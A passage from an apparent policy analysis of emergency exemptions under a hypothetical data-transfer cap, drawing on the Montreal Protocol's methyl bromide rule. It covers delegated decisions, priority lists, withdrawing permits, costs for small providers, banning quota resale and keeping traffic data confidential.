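Under the Montreal Protocol, UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after notifying the secretariat. The secretariat and the expert panel then judge the use by the normal criteria and report to the next meeting of members. By 2024, the 20-tonne limit was more than five times the total approved for critical uses that year. A fixed emergency limit for bandwidth could also become large relative to the approved exemptions, so it would need regular review.

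Under a link cap, the provider's duty engineer should make the first decision on an exemption and notify the regulator within minutes. The regulator's duty officer could stop the exemption if the claim was clearly false, and would have to approve any extension beyond, say, eight hours. A council of governments couldn't meet fast enough to make either decision, so a treaty should delegate both in advance and require immediate notice to the other members.

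The provider should file a priority list with its application, with services such as payments, hospitals and emergency calls at the top. If it instead chose whose data goes first during the emergency, it might favor its own services or its largest customers. The regulator can approve the list before any emergency and check afterward that the provider followed it.

Withdrawal has to punish the provider without leaving the bank unprotected. If the audit finds misuse, the regulator could immediately cut the quota to the rate that the bank's records support, place an inspector at the site and refuse the provider any new exemptions. Moving the bank's original 60 petabytes to another provider at 190 gigabits per second would take 29 days, so full withdrawal should come with more than a month's notice. The regulator could shorten the notice period by granting a temporary permit for the move. If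 the bank helped with the misuse, it should keep only the flow of payment records while it moves.

### Large and small providers

A cap of 1 terabit per second would rarely affect a small provider that leases a few 100-gigabit links. A 25-gigabit cap would affect large and small providers alike, and the small ones would find exemptions harder to get. If an application costs $200,000 in meters, records and staff time, that is about $1,050 per gigabit for the 190 gigabits per second in the bank example, but $40,000 per gigabit for a small provider that needs only 5. The regulator could reduce this gap by supplying standard meters and accepting joint applications from small providers.

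Large providers can also pass copies between their own sites, move work to places with spare allowance, and reroute traffic over their own fiber. A small provider with two sites and a fixed lease has few of these options, and its lease may not let it rent out capacity that the cap leaves idle. Small providers often share a building, and if the law gives the building one allowance, they have to divide it, while a large provider next door has a whole allowance to itself. Separate allowances for each company would be fairer, but the law would have to treat companies with the same owner as one, or a developer could multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

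An exemption is also worth money. A quota of 190 gigabits per second can carry about 749 million gigabytes a year. If the cap raised transfer prices by 2 cents per gigabyte, a provider that resold the whole quota would gain about $15 million a year. The permit should therefore forbid resale and belong to the bank, so the bank can take it to a cheaper provider. Otherwise large providers with many exemptions could use them to keep customers.

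### Keeping customers' data secret

The regulator mostly needs volumes, times and addresses, so it doesn't need to read the bank's records. The bank can open any restored sample on its own premises, so the inspector never needs a copy.

Even traffic volumes can be sensitive. A sudden rise in the bank's changes might reveal heavy trading, and rivals would learn from a provider's application how much its customers store. The regulator should keep hourly figures confidential and give reviewers who work for competitors only summaries without names.

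Some information still has to be public so that outsiders can see whether exemptions are growing. The methyl bromide rules require the secretariat to post a summary of each request within ten days, giving the country, the crop or other use, the quantity and why alternatives won't work. A bandwidth regulator could publish the type of use, the rate requested, the rate granted and the expiry date without naming the bank. It could also publish each quarter's total volume of exempt traffic a few months later.
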